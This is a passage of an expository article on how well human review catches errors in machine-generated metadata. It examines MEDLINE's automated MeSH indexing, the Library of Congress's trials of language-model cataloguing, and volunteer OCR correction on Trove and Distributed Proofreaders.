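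According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, curators concentrate on what matters most to users, such as clinical trials, systematic reviews, and articles about genes or proteins, so the third of records they review is not a random sample. The library also sends them cases of known ambiguity and some random sets. For MTIA, the library kept a list of headings that figures of speech might trigger, and it said that curators reviewed every article with one of those headings. Curators generally finish their review within two weeks of an article's indexing.

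This is a reasonable way to use limited staff time, because a missing "clinical trial" label harms more searches than a missing heading in a rarely searched field. But it limits how many errors the library can catch. Suppose curators catch 80% of the errors in the third of records they review. If errors are spread evenly across the database, they catch only 27% of all errors. If the selection is good enough that the reviewed records contain half of all errors, they catch 40%.

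Choosing records by topic can also leave out the areas where the software does worst. The library selects genes and trials partly because people search for them often, while MTIX is weaker on sociology and health policy. Choosing records by the software's own labels can also miss errors. If the library reviews articles labelled as clinical trials, and the software fails to label one, that article never reaches the curator who would have noticed. Checking records that contain risky headings has the same limitation, since it can catch a heading that was wrongly added but not one that was left out.

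A random set can include any record, even one with a problem nobody has thought of. Such a set could show how many errors remain in the unreviewed two-thirds. The library doesn't say how large its random sets are or what curators find in them.

Curators don't correct every error in the records they do open. According to a message on a librarians' mailing list, cited in *Still a filtering failure?* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2026), curators change a heading only if they are sure it is wrong, and generally add missing headings only from a narrow set. This strictness prevents unneeded edits but lowers the catch rate, most of all for omissions.

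### What outside librarians found

Medical librarians noticed the change in their own searches and began to collect examples, some under the social media hashtag #meshfail. Several then ran formal studies, most of which tested MTIA or an older system. Later summaries don't always make this clear.

The best-known example comes from *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, in which Wilson checked all 1,705 records that, as of June 2024, software had indexed without human review under the heading for the apple genus, *Malus*. Wilson read the titles and abstracts, and the full text in doubtful cases, and found that 135 articles (7.9%) had nothing to do with the fruit or the tree. In 80 of them the software had treated a figure of speech, such as "bad apples" or "comparing apples to apples", as a reference to actual apples. Another 50 contained a name or term such as Apple Inc. or "thorn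 apple".

MTIX made none of the 135 errors, but it had indexed only 82 of the records. At their error rate of about 8%, the older versions would have made six or seven errors in that many records, so this is fairly good evidence that MTIX handles the word better. The problem may not be gone, though, because zero errors in 82 records is still compatible with a true error rate of 3% or 4%. Giustini and colleagues nevertheless attribute all 135 errors to MTIX in their 2026 review.

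Wilson's study also shows a gap in how records were selected for review. "Apple" is an obvious word to find in figures of speech, yet no curator had reviewed these records. Either *Malus* wasn't on the National Library of Medicine's list of risky headings or the curators hadn't got to it. Four months earlier, the library had told searchers they should not usually need to adjust their searches for this type of mistake.

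To study omissions, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues drew 998 random records that MTIA had indexed without review in February and March 2023, then excluded 287 that had too little information or fell outside the health sciences. For each of the other 711, two librarians separately listed the article's main concepts from its title and abstract before seeing its headings, so the headings could not influence their lists. They then compared the concepts with the headings and found the headings adequate for 53% of the records. In 43.2%, a significant concept was missing. For example, an article on flu vaccination after cardiovascular events had no heading for cardiovascular disease. In 9.6%, the software had used a broad heading where a more precise one existed.

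They also came across odd headings that MTIA had added, but didn't count them. MTIA gave the heading "Copper" to an article that abbreviated chronic urticaria as "CU". It gave "Infant, Newborn" to a study of undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia, probably because most similar articles in the database were about infants.

The librarians did not put any human-indexed records through the test that produced the 47% failure rate, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed. They were also searchers, not trained indexers, and the two screeners did not have to agree on an article's main concepts. In *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) describe a plan to repeat the study with records indexed by MTIX, with the screeners agreeing on the concepts first. They presented the plan in June 2026, before they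 had results.

The clearest comparison between versions concerns a search filter. People who compile systematic reviews of medical treatments often exclude animal research by removing every record that has an animal heading but not the heading "Humans". If the software omits "Humans", the filter can remove a study of human patients. Askin and colleagues took records that the filter had removed from a standard search for randomised trials, and two people read each one to see whether it described a human study, defined broadly enough to include laboratory work on human cells. The first three rows come from their 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 follow-up.

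| How the records were indexed | Dates | Records removed by the filter | Human studies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only, before MTIX | 2021–2022 | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) |
| Software, then a curator | 2021–2022 | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) |
| Person only | 2021–2022 | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) |
| MTIX only | May–December 2024 | 2,285 | 25 (1.1%) |

The percentages are shares of the records that the filter removed, so they don't measure the share of all human studies that a searcher would lose. The gap was larger for randomised trials in a clinical setting. The filter removed 67 that only software had indexed (1.4%), 7 indexed with curation (0.23%) and 5 indexed by humans (0.20%). Either the library wasn't yet reviewing all clinical trials when it processed those 67 records, or its selection had missed them.

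Software followed by a curator did about as well as a person working alone. This is the closest we have to evidence that the remaining review works, but the library chose which records to curate, and those may have been easier to begin with. MTIX without any review then did better than all three. The articles and years differ, so this isn't a strict comparison of MTIX with human indexers, but the fall from 4.2% to 1.1% is too large to be chance. It also fits the library's own tests, where MTIX had an F1 score of 96% for "Humans".

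The evidence of bias in the tags for men and women is the oldest and thinnest. Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, ran twenty articles from the year 2000 through a public version of the older suggestion program, which Wilson dates to 2011. The program tended to rank "Male" above "Female" and often left out check tags or misused them. Twenty articles are enough to suspect a bias but too few to establish its rate. A larger study of patents, cited by Askin and colleagues, found that the program was right 93% of the time when it assigned "Female", but assigned the tag in only 65% of the cases where it belonged. Neither study tested MTIX, whose check tags are much better overall. But MTIX learned from past indexing, so someone should test it separately for each sex.

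### Errors that a search doesn't show

The library says it learns of errors from its curators, its own test sets and the public. It answers every public report, and some have led to general fixes. *Characterizing curation*, a conference talk, reports that the phrase "red flags" no longer produces a heading for emblems and insignia, and that "sex assigned at birth" no longer produces "Infant". With MTIA, staff could respond to a single complaint by changing a faulty trigger and then correcting similar records across the database. A neural network has no single trigger to change, so the same complaint may now take longer to deal with.

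Part of the checking has thus moved from paid reviewers, who opened every article, to people who are looking for something else and see only what their searches return. Wilson describes a *Nature Cancer* editorial, "Tackling Metastasis", that in May 2025 had the headings "Football" and "Athletic Performance" but none for cancer. Someone searching for football research would find it, see the mistake and perhaps report it. A cancer researcher who searched by heading would not see the article, and so would not report the missing heading. Public reports are therefore likely to over-represent wrong headings, while most of MTIX's real errors are omissions.

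Librarians had to look outside ordinary search results to find omissions. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues drew records at random, while Askin and colleagues read the records a filter had excluded. Counting how often each heading appears over time takes less work. Askin and colleagues cite one such count, which found a sharp drop in "adult", "newborn", "female" and "male" during the MTIA years. A searcher had also told the library that "United Kingdom" and "Sensitivity and Specificity" had become much rarer. Staff replied that they knew of the pattern but had not yet formally analysed it. A sudden drop is a reason to check a heading, but it doesn't prove an error, since indexers may have overused the heading before.

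Even a corrected record can cause trouble, because its headings may change overnight and the only sign is a new modification date. Two people who run the same search a week apart can get different results without knowing why. *Characterizing curation* describes a public log of such changes that librarians are building. They downloaded all 25,439 records that PubMed added over five days and now download them again regularly to see what curators change.

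### The library's case and the critics'

The library's strongest argument is that an article waiting 145 days for its headings can't be found by a heading search in that time, however good the indexing eventually is. When the backlog stood at 850,000 articles, the old system was in effect omitting all their headings. Human indexers were also inconsistent, and they too left "Humans" off some human studies. The software has also improved quickly, and MTIX corrected at least two of the faults that librarians documented in its predecessors.

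The critics reply that speed matters less when an omission is permanent. Askin and colleagues found that some of the faulty records from their first study were still uncorrected years after publication. They add that hundreds of systematic reviews published in the MTIA period used the affected filter, and nobody knows whether the missing studies would have changed any conclusions. The library has considered running MTIX on older records, but only to a limited extent, and this would make earlier searches harder to reproduce. The indexing errors may also have affected some groups more than others. Askin and colleagues cite a study which found that none of about 100 MTIA records that should have had the heading for intersex people had it.

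The critics seem to be right about MTIA, whose recall of 49% was low even by the library's own measure. Their case against MTIX is much weaker so far. Giustini and colleagues conclude that MTIX isn't yet fully equivalent to human indexing, which may be true given how many headings it misses, but most of the studies they reviewed are older than MTIX. The two independent results on MTIX, 82 correct apple records and the 1.1% in the filter study, are favourable but address narrow questions. We won't know how often MTIX misses an article's main concept until Amar-Zifkin and Landry report.

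### What the next version can be tested against

The library trains MTIX on human indexing and scores it against human indexing. This works while the software is clearly worse than people, but the score becomes less informative as the software catches up. MTIX's F1 score of 74% is equivalent to about 59% on the measure used to compare pairs of indexers. In the 1983 study, two human indexers agreed on 48% of main headings. The comparison is rough because MTIX's figure also covers check tags and publication types, which indexers apply more consistently, but it suggests that MTIX may already match an indexer about as well as another indexer would. A better version could then score lower, because any improvement on the original record counts as a mistake. Staff can tell improvements from errors only by reading the articles, so the library did this for 185 articles rather than its whole test set.

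Past human indexing wasn't fully independent of software either. The library says it trained MTIX only on records with no input from MTIA. But those records go back to 2007, when indexers were already consulting the older program's suggestions, so some of what MTIX learned as human judgement may reflect that program's influence.

Human indexers now supply almost no new answers for testing indexing software. The BioASQ contest relied on them for the correct answers for new articles. According to *Overview of BioASQ 2022* (2022), the organisers had to discard one of that year's test sets because software had indexed all of its articles, and they ended the indexing contest after ten years.

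The vocabulary keeps changing, and MTIX can't learn a new heading without many examples of articles that should and shouldn't have it. Because people no longer index many articles by hand, the library handles new headings with word matching and hand-written rules, much as MTIA did. It is looking for ways to generate training examples, possibly with the help of other AI. Training on examples made by software could carry mistakes from one version into the next. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues similarly warn that errors copied from similar articles will become more common if future indexing is based on machine-indexed records.

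The curated third is a poor substitute for human indexing because curators start from the software's list and seldom add to it. A new version that made the same omissions as MTIX would therefore score well against their records. The human records from before 2022 avoid this problem, but they contain no articles on newer treatments and none of the newest headings. When someone asked in the webinar what fall in performance would prompt action, the library answered that it had set no threshold because it didn't expect a decline. That expectation is plausible if neither the software nor medicine changes, but a test set that ends in 2022 won't show any decline caused by changes in medicine.

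The filter study suggests testing indexing with simple questions that have clear answers. Anyone can tell whether a study involved people by reading it, regardless of the heading an indexer chose, so Askin and colleagues could apply one definition to MTIA, MTIX and human indexers. The method would also work for patients' sex and age or the type of study, but not for judging an article's main subject.

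The library would need fresh human indexing to make those judgements. It could have two people independently index a random sample of new articles from the full text, without seeing MTIX's output, and have a third person settle their differences. Indexing 1,000 articles twice would take 500 hours at the old required pace of four articles an hour. At $10 an article each time, it would cost about $20,000, plus the third person's time, for a database that adds more than a million articles a year. It may be harder to keep enough people who still index from scratch. The same work could also supply some of the missing examples for new headings, as long as the library kept the test articles out of the training data.

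## Library of Congress cataloguers reviewing machine-made records

The Library of Congress has a large backlog of uncatalogued e-books, and since 2022 it has been testing whether software can draft their records. Unlike the National Library of Medicine, it still expects a person to review every record before publication. In its experiments, it compares the software's output with records cataloguers had already made, and asks cataloguers who tried the software for their opinions. The trials were too short to show whether reviewers get better or worse over the years.

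### The e-books and the models

The project, Exploring Computational Description, began in August 2022. Its leaders, Saccucci and Potter, describe the test set in *Assessing Machine Learning for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (2025). The set contained about 23,000 e-books with their existing catalogue records. More than half came from Cataloging in Publication, a scheme in which the Library catalogues books before they come out. A contractor, Digirati, tested five tools on this set. One was Annif, a subject-indexing tool from the National Library of Finland. The others included general language software and a program that extracts bibliographic details from scientific papers. Between them, the tools had to produce titles, authors, identifiers, dates, genres and subject headings.

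For the second phase, in 2023–24, the Library supplied almost 120,000 e-books, according to the Library of Congress' *ECD2 Data Processing Plans*. Digirati now tested how well large language models, mainly from Mistral, could produce complete records in MARC, the standard format for library catalogues. The Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description*, the final presentation of this phase, reports that the best results for every field came from models that Digirati had trained further on 1,570 existing records and scored on 400 others.

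### Accuracy by field

The Library published several accounts under the title *Exploring Computational Description*, including the first phase's final presentation, its executive summary and a project page covering both phases. Their figures don't agree, so the table gives the range across these and the Library's other reports.

| Field | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as ISBNs | about 85% | over 95% |
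| Titles and authors | 65–80% | up to 99% |
| Subject headings | 26% | 46% |
| Genre | under 30% | under 50% |
| Dates | – | 50% or less |

The range for titles and authors doesn't show progress over time. The final presentation gives typical performance as 65% to 80%, while the executive summary of the same phase gives over 95%. The 99% figure comes from *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (2025), a conference talk. The difference is probably due in part to the tests, since some first-phase tests used marked-up fragments of e-books, whereas the second-phase models had to find the same details in a whole book.

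The Library set an F1 score of 95% as its quality threshold. Saccucci, one of the project's leaders, says in the Library of Congress interview *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* that only the Library's own control number reached it. This was an easy field because the number usually appears on the copyright page, according to ai4lam's notes on a talk about the project, *Metadata/Discovery WG May Monthly Meeting* (2024).

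The copyright page may have helped with other fields too. Many of the e-books contain a block of the Library's own pre-publication cataloguing, which can include subject headings. At the end of the second phase, the Library still didn't know how much the models relied on those blocks. If they relied on them heavily, they would do worse on e-books without one.

For subject headings, the interview gives 35% for Annif and an F1 score of 26% for the language models. If a model and a cataloguer each choose four headings for a book, an F1 score of 26% means they share about one. Saccucci and Potter (2024), in a talk also titled *Exploring Computational Description*, say the second-phase models got subject fields right 46% of the time. This figure may be higher because it gives credit for parts of a heading.

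The scores were low partly because the vocabulary is so large. Library of Congress Subject Headings offers about 450,000 subjects. The 23,000 e-books in the first phase had about 26,000 different headings, but only 1,800 of these appeared three or more times, and software can't learn much about a heading from one or two examples.

As with MEDLINE, the scoring also counts a heading as correct only if it matches the existing record. Yet cataloguers chose exactly the same subjects only 30% to 50% of the time in research cited in the final presentation. At that level of agreement, a second cataloguer would also fall far short of the 95% threshold. The Library's cataloguers who reviewed the first-phase output judged many of the non-matching headings acceptable. The scores therefore understate the quality of the models' subject headings, although anchoring may have made the cataloguers lenient.

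### Checking a title and checking a subject

A reviewer can check a title or an author's name against the title page in a few seconds, but to judge subject headings, a cataloguer has to know what the book is about and how much of it deals with each topic. The second-phase presentation includes a sample record for *TV Socialism* by Aniko Imre with five subject headings, among them one for the history of socialism in Eastern Europe and one for television and politics there. If the heading for television and politics were missing, the record would still look complete.

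An author's name is easy to copy, but it can be hard to tell which person it refers to. The Library keeps a separate entry for each author, so when several people share a name, a cataloguer has to use clues such as a birth date or profession to decide which of them wrote the book. The entry for the wrong John Smith looks as plausible as the entry for the right one, and the e-book may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

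If a model gets 99% of titles right, a cataloguer will see a wrong one about once in a hundred books. In Wolfe's search experiment, people missed many of the targets that were this rare. Cataloguers should miss fewer, because comparing two lines of text is easier than searching a cluttered picture, but someone who has just approved 99 correct titles could easily approve one with a missing subtitle without checking it.

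### Choosing from suggestions

The first phase produced two simple prototypes for cataloguers to try. In the subject prototype, a model identified an e-book's main topics and converted them into official headings. The screen listed these with broader, narrower and related headings. The cataloguer picked the right ones and then compared them with the book's existing record. In the name prototype, a model found the author's name in the text and listed possible matches from the Library's file. The cataloguer then chose among them.

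The second-phase prototype started from a record drafted by a language model. A search then listed the official names and headings closest in meaning to the model's, with the best matches first. The design also included confidence levels and links to related books, and cataloguers could accept or reject each suggestion. But the search compared the official headings with the model's prediction, not with the book, so if the model got the book's subject wrong, the top suggestion could closely match that wrong subject.

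Expert reviewers also rated the subject suggestions as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong, and they left about 250 comments on the wrong ones. Some comments were about form, such as subdivisions in the wrong order, and others were about content, such as a heading that left out some of the places the book covers.

Errors of form seem to be typical of language models. Chan, in *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, says that these models tend to produce headings that look plausible but break the cataloguing rules. Software can fix this by replacing each one with the nearest official heading, but the reviewer then no longer sees the garbled heading, which was a sign that something had gone wrong. If the official heading doesn't fit the book, only someone who knows the book will notice.

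Cataloguers reacted better than Saccucci had expected. They found the official headings and names helpful, and liked seeing a suggestion next to the passage it came from. They were less keen on the automatic summaries, which some found too long, and had mixed opinions of the suggestions. In interviews for the second phase, they doubted that software could produce accurate and complete subject headings without expert review. About 12 cataloguers took part in testing, according to Schumann, Kühler and Mergel (2026), in *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books*. The prototype testers were volunteers, so they may have been more open to such software than their colleagues.

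In the first phase, the cataloguers liked the MARC record best, approving of it almost unanimously. This was apparently the book's existing record, in which case they were praising a tool that showed them the answer, which it could not do for an uncatalogued e-book because no such record exists.

The Library's reports don't record how long cataloguers took with the prototypes or how much time they saved. One person Schumann and colleagues interviewed thought such projects might at first take more work than cataloguing the book. OCLC, which runs a shared catalogue for libraries worldwide, now offers suggested headings in its own software. Cataloguers in its pilot reported saving up to 20 minutes per title, according to Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*. That figure is the best case from the company's own pilot, and some of the saving could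 come from reading less of the book.

### Headings missing from the list

The reports also don't include how many wrong suggestions cataloguers accepted, or how often they noticed a missing heading. The four ratings applied only to headings on the screen. Reviewers could perhaps have mentioned a missing heading in a comment, but nothing prompted them to.

Choosing headings from a list is a different task from finding them. Without suggestions, a cataloguer at the Library reads the introduction or the publisher's summary, works out what the book is about, and turns that into headings, usually fewer than five. They then look at how the Library has catalogued similar books. With a list, the cataloguer can check whether each suggestion fits without asking what else the book is about, which they would need to do to find a missing heading.

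Dobreski and Hastings (2025) say in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging* that subject cataloguers must quickly understand a complex work and be fluent in the heading system. A list of suggested headings mostly helps with the second, by reminding the cataloguer which official heading to use for a topic. The cataloguer still needs to understand the book to know which topics belong in the record.

Suppose a book needs four headings and the software suggests five, of which two are right. A cataloguer who judges every suggestion correctly will keep two and reject three. Measured by those decisions alone, the cataloguer's work is perfect, but the finished record has only half the headings it needs. The software made five errors, three wrong headings and two missing ones, and the cataloguer caught three of them, a catch rate of 60%.

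The prototypes gave cataloguers some help in finding headings the software had missed. If a suggestion was too general, the right heading might be among the narrower ones listed next to it. Related books could also remind a cataloguer of a heading they had overlooked. Neither feature would help much if the software had missed a whole topic and found the wrong related books as a result. The ai4lam notes mention that the software did not label one book as fiction because nothing in the text said it was. A cataloguer would spot that omission at once, because they know what a novel looks like, but would find it much harder to notice a missing topic in a book on an unfamiliar subject.

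Cataloguers may rely on suggestions most when a subject is unfamiliar. In *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool*, a cataloguer says that a similar tool was useful for science and engineering theses on topics beyond their own knowledge. As with MEDLINE's indexers, the people who most need the suggestions are the least able to notice what is missing from them. Another cataloguer, writing in *Leave the Judgment to Me*, is more sceptical and has significant concerns about letting AI choose subject headings. They began to think about the issue while working on a difficult book about conservation and sovereignty in Myanmar.

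Missing headings can also affect later versions of the software. OCLC says that cataloguers' choices help improve future recommendations. To learn about headings it failed to suggest, the software would need to learn from the headings cataloguers add themselves, as well as from the suggestions they accept or ignore.

The Library could use e-books it already has to measure how often reviewers fail to add a correct heading that isn't suggested. It could hide a book's existing record, remove from the list of suggestions a heading that several cataloguers agree is correct, and count how often reviewers add it themselves. Other cataloguers could work on the same books without a list, which would show how often people miss that heading anyway.

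### Later work at the Library and abroad

A third phase began in August 2024. The Library planned to use pre-publication proofs, which are closer to cataloguers' daily work. Cataloguers would review the output in their editor for BIBFRAME, a newer format meant to replace MARC. In August 2025, the conference talk reported that accuracy for subjects and genres was still below 50%. Much of this testing used small or early language models, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current ones could do.

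The Library has since tried another approach, described in Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026). Staff converted about 20.3 million catalogue records into lists of numbers that represent their content, and have tested a subject assistant that uses these lists in the BIBFRAME editor. When a new record has no subject headings, the assistant finds the most similar existing records, and the cataloguer can reuse or adapt their headings.

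The Library says this carries "no risk in generating false or hallucinated subject headings", because every suggestion comes from a real record. But a real heading can still be wrong for the book, as happened when MEDLINE's software borrowed headings from similar articles. If cataloguers left a topic out of the records for earlier books, the assistant has no heading to borrow and could repeat the omission. Reviewers may also be less inclined to question its suggestions, since they are all official headings that cataloguers have used before.

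Some national libraries already index by machine. According to the first-phase presentation, the German National Library launched an automatic indexing system built on Annif in April 2022, and Finland's national library uses Annif in its own service. The presentation doesn't cover how either library checks the results or whether its staff catch the errors. The German system has been running for more than four years. If the same people have checked its output throughout, their work could show whether reviewers change with experience. The Library of Congress trials were too short to show this.

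## Volunteers correcting scanned text and transcriptions

Volunteers have been correcting scanned newspapers and books for much longer than the Library of Congress has been testing its tools, and some have done so for 25 years. Their accuracy is easier to measure than a cataloguer's, because anyone can compare the corrected text with the image of the page. The studies compare text before and after correction, or volunteers with different amounts of practice, but none tracks the same volunteers' accuracy over the years.

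### Correcting a newspaper line by line

One of the largest projects is Trove, the National Library of Australia's website for digitised newspapers and other collections, which opened in 2009. Readers see a newspaper article's OCR text next to the scanned image, and the site highlights the line in the image that they are correcting. Once they save the new text, other people's searches can find it. Nobody has to approve a correction, and anyone can change the line again later. Clematide, Furrer and Volk (2018), in *Crowdsourcing the OCR Ground Truth of a German and French Cultural Heritage*, note that users can look through each other's recent corrections and ask the library to undo bad ones.

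OCR errors are harder to notice when they form real words. In the Swiss yearbooks that Clematide and colleagues studied, the software often read "und" ("and") as "nnd", an obvious error to a German reader. But it also read "von" ("of") as "Ton" ("sound"), and the place name "Elmer" as "Eimer" ("bucket").

### Accuracy before and after correction

In *Crowdsourcing the world's cultural heritage* (2013), Zarndt, Geiger and colleagues counted errors in 176 lines from the California Digital Newspaper Collection, where volunteers correct text much as they do on Trove. The last column is calculated from the other two.

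| Newspaper | Characters right before | Characters right after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Rural Press | 92.6% | 99.3% | 91% |
| San Francisco Call | 92.6% | 99.6% | 95% |
| Los Angeles Herald | 88.7% | 99.1% | 92% |
| Livermore Herald | 88.6% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Daily Alta California | 88.2% | 99.9% | 99% |
| California Farmer | 86.5% | 98.3% or 99.8% | 87% or 99% |
| Sausalito News | 70.4% | 100% | 100% |

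(The paper gives both figures for the California Farmer.) These catch rates are high, but the sample is tiny. At about 40 characters a line, it has some 7,000 characters, or about 1,000 per newspaper, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about one character. The lines also came from the most active correctors, who may be better than the rest.

Zarndt and colleagues estimate word accuracy by raising character accuracy to the fifth power, since English words average five letters. By this method, 90% character accuracy gives only 59% word accuracy. This matters to people searching for family names, especially long ones, which are more likely to contain an error. The estimate is probably slightly low, because errors tend to cluster in smudged words.

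The Swiss project has much better measurements. In 2014 Clematide and colleagues asked readers of the Swiss Alpine Club's magazine to correct the scanned text of the club's yearbooks from 1864 to 1899, about 21,000 pages. Volunteers clicked on a wrong word, saw where it appeared in the page image and typed the correction. They finished in seven months.

To check the result, the researchers cut the text into snippets of one or two printed lines, because isolated words are tiring to proofread and often need context. They drew about 1,440 snippets at random, with each yearbook and language represented in proportion. They had calculated beforehand how much text they needed to measure an error rate of around 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, and the sample of about 170,000 characters was enough. Two people independently checked every snippet against the image. They found errors in 72 of about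 25,000 words, so 99.7% of the words were right.

That figure is a better measure of the final text than of the volunteers' skill, because about 98% of the words were already correct before they started. The volunteers removed an estimated 85% of the word errors. This estimate assumes that every change they made was a real correction, so the true catch rate may be a bit lower. Most of the errors they missed were small, such as missing commas and accents, or "Clnbhütte" for "Clubhütte" (a club's mountain hut).

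### Corrected lines and the whole collection

The Alpine volunteers worked through every page, but Trove is far too big for that. GLAM Workbench's *Corrections of OCRd text in Trove's newspapers*, a tutorial on analysing the archive's data, reports that 6.4% of about 250 million articles have at least one correction, which may be to a single word.

Suppose the OCR gets 90% of characters right and volunteers raise an article to 99.5%. Even if they had fully corrected every article they worked on, and all articles were equally long, accuracy across the whole collection would rise only from 90% to 90.6%. A searcher therefore can't infer much about an article picked at random from high accuracy on corrected lines.

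Volunteers have corrected something in 74% of family notices, such as births and deaths, but in only 3% of advertising, so readers looking for ancestors get much cleaner text than the overall figure suggests. But volunteers often find articles by searching the uncorrected text. In *Seven million milestones*, a profile of Trove's leading corrector, stmorris describes how he works through a newspaper with a list of search terms for deaths, then for births and marriages. He includes alternative spellings, but an article won't come up if the software has garbled every word he searches for.

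### Who does the work, and whether they improve

A few people do a large share of the correcting. Clematide and colleagues report that at the end of 2016 Trove had about 46,000 registered users, and the top ten had made almost 10% of the corrections. In California the top ten had made 54.5%. The work there was even more concentrated in 2013, when one person accounted for about a third of all corrected lines. When one volunteer does that much, a change in their habits could noticeably affect the accuracy of the whole collection.

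The most active volunteers also tend to stay. Trove's leading corrector started in 2009 and had corrected more than 7 million lines by 2022. Zarndt and colleagues found no decline in the output of California's top correctors over the project's first two years. When they sampled individual volunteers' lines, they found that the volunteers had removed between 87% and 100% of the errors. But at least two of the volunteers' figures are identical to those of a single newspaper in the table above, so the differences may be due to the newspapers as much as the volunteers.

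The best data on how practice affects proofreading come from Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer site founded in 2000 that prepares e-books for Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Several people check each page in turn, so volunteers can measure how often the next person still finds something to change. The site's *Confidence in Page Tests*, a set of analyses that volunteers made around 2008, groups 23,552 pages by how many pages the proofreader had done before.

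| Pages done before | Pages in the sample | Share the next reader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 291 | 71% |
| 100–999 | 4,407 | 40% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 12,964 | 44% |
| 10,000 or more | 5,890 | 49% |

The first hundred pages or so of practice seem to help, although the group of beginners is small. After that, proofreaders with more practice do slightly worse. The volunteer who did the analysis had predicted this, suspecting that the most prolific proofreaders work too fast, but had no data on time to test the idea. Veterans may also take on harder books, and some of the next reader's changes will have been matters of taste. Another volunteer plotted the number of pages people had done against a different measure of quality and found almost no relationship.

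This table, like the comparisons of junior and senior radiologists, compares different people, so the improvement after the first hundred pages may appear only because weaker beginners left. The site's records link each page to a proofreader and a date, so someone could use them to follow the same people over time.

### Complaints about implausibly fast correctors

Trove ranks its volunteers by the number of lines they have corrected, and some users suspect others of inflating their totals. The National Library of Australia's *FOI 6/25* (2025), a freedom of information release, covers complaints about Trove users and how staff handled them. In July 2025 a user alleged that someone was making 2,000 corrections in an hour or two, five to ten times as fast as other accomplished correctors. That would be one every two to four seconds, whereas the library assumed 15 seconds a line when it estimated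 the value of its volunteers' work in 2012. The library replied that it could not share information about users or their methods, but would look into the person's recent activity and act if it found a breach of Trove's terms of use (National Library of Australia, 2025). Staff reviewed twenty articles after a similar report that month, but their findings are blacked out in the published copy of the National Library of Australia's *Report for Trove User moderation* (2025).

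An earlier case shows that a suspicious total can have an innocent explanation. The National Library of Australia's *Trove User moderation* (2025) describes an investigation into a volunteer whom others had reported for "spurious" and very fast corrections. Staff found that the volunteer's latest 500 corrections covered only 20 articles. The volunteer was repeatedly saving the same lines, sometimes after changing one letter, and each save added to the total. Staff found a few trivial edits, but also meaningful corrections in every article. They judged the transcripts "significantly improved" but warned the volunteer about the method.

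In another case, the volunteer had deleted lines to make the transcript's layout match the page. This broke the links between text and image, and the National Library of Australia undid some of the work. None of this shows that anyone used software to make corrections. As with other edit counts, staff could not tell much from the totals about how many errors a person had caught, so they had to open the articles to judge the work.

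### What each round still finds

At Distributed Proofreaders, one volunteer corrects the OCR text by comparing it with the page image. A second volunteer and then a third check the corrected text against the same image. Volunteers add formatting such as italics in two more rounds, and one person then assembles the book. Volunteers have to qualify for the later rounds.

One analysis in the *Tests* followed 3,462 pages through these rounds. A later reader found something the first had missed on 43% of them. At least 18% still had something to find after the second reader, and at least 6% after the third. A separate check of 1,241 pages, most of which had been through two or three rounds, found 100 significant errors, about one every twelve pages. More than 99.99% of characters were right.

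The volunteers also tried sending the same book back through the first round, which is open to everyone. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Perpetual P1* describes the plan to repeat the round up to ten times. The first book was *The Planet Strappers*, a novel of about 150 pages. The table leaves out hyphens and dashes, and the share is calculated from the errors known to remain at that point.

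| Reading | Errors removed in the normal rounds | Errors removed in repeated first rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 205 (75%) | 205 (75%) |
| Second | 55 (75%) | 55 (75%) |
| Third | 9 (50%) | 8 (44%) |

The first reading was the same in both cases. In this book, readers with extra qualifications did hardly any better than readers without them. But Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, which covers a much larger set of books, reports that third-round readers found more errors than second-round readers when both started from similarly clean text.

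The drop in the third reading is more relevant to what happens as machines improve. If every reader had caught 75%, about 4 of the original 274 errors would have remained after three readings, but 9 or 10 did. More generally, the *Algorithm* page states that a typical proofreader finds a smaller share of a page's errors when there are fewer of them. It suggests that either the remaining errors are harder to see or people become inattentive when there is little to correct.

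There is good evidence for the first explanation. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Miscellaneous Analysis* lists the changes most typical of each round. First-round readers mostly replace wrong letters, while third-round readers add missing punctuation and swap commas for full stops. The second explanation would fit the experiments on rare targets, but nobody can confirm it from these records, because the cleaner pages also had the harder errors. The volunteers wrote that if an experiment did confirm it, it would make sense to insert errors into pages to make proofreaders more effective.

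Repeated proofreading doesn't bring the number of changes down to zero. In *The Planet Strappers*, volunteers changed about 11 words in every 10,000 on the fourth reading and 76 on the eighth, although hardly any OCR errors were left by then. On the tenth they found no OCR errors but still changed 37. Most of the work had become unneeded edits, with people altering hyphens and ellipses, reversing each other's choices and adding notes about other people's notes.

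The site still uses three rounds of proofreading and two of formatting. In a post on Distributed Proofreaders (2026), a member since 2001 writes that he has compared a few of its books with versions from other digital libraries and found far fewer errors in the site's versions. He accepts that small errors, such as a comma in place of a full stop, may remain.

### How much a second reader adds

Suppose a text contains 100 errors and each of two readers catches 80%. If their misses are independent, the second reader catches 80% of the 20 errors that the first one missed, and 4 remain. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second reader adds nothing and 20 remain. The general rule, with c as each reader's catch rate and r as the correlation between their misses, is:

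share missed by both = (1 − c)² + r × c × (1 − c)

This gives 4% when r is 0 and 20% when r is 1. Real readers are somewhere in between, because some errors are hard for everyone.

*The Planet Strappers* gives a rough idea of where. Two different second readings started from the same text. Each caught 55 errors, of which 40 were the same, so each also caught 15 that the other missed. The mathematician George Pólya devised a formula for estimating what both readers missed:

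missed by both = (only first × only second) ÷ both

Here Pólya's formula gives 15 × 15 ÷ 40, or about 6. But according to the *Tests* page, the number of errors later known was roughly three times as high, or about 17. The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and its estimate is too low when they aren't.
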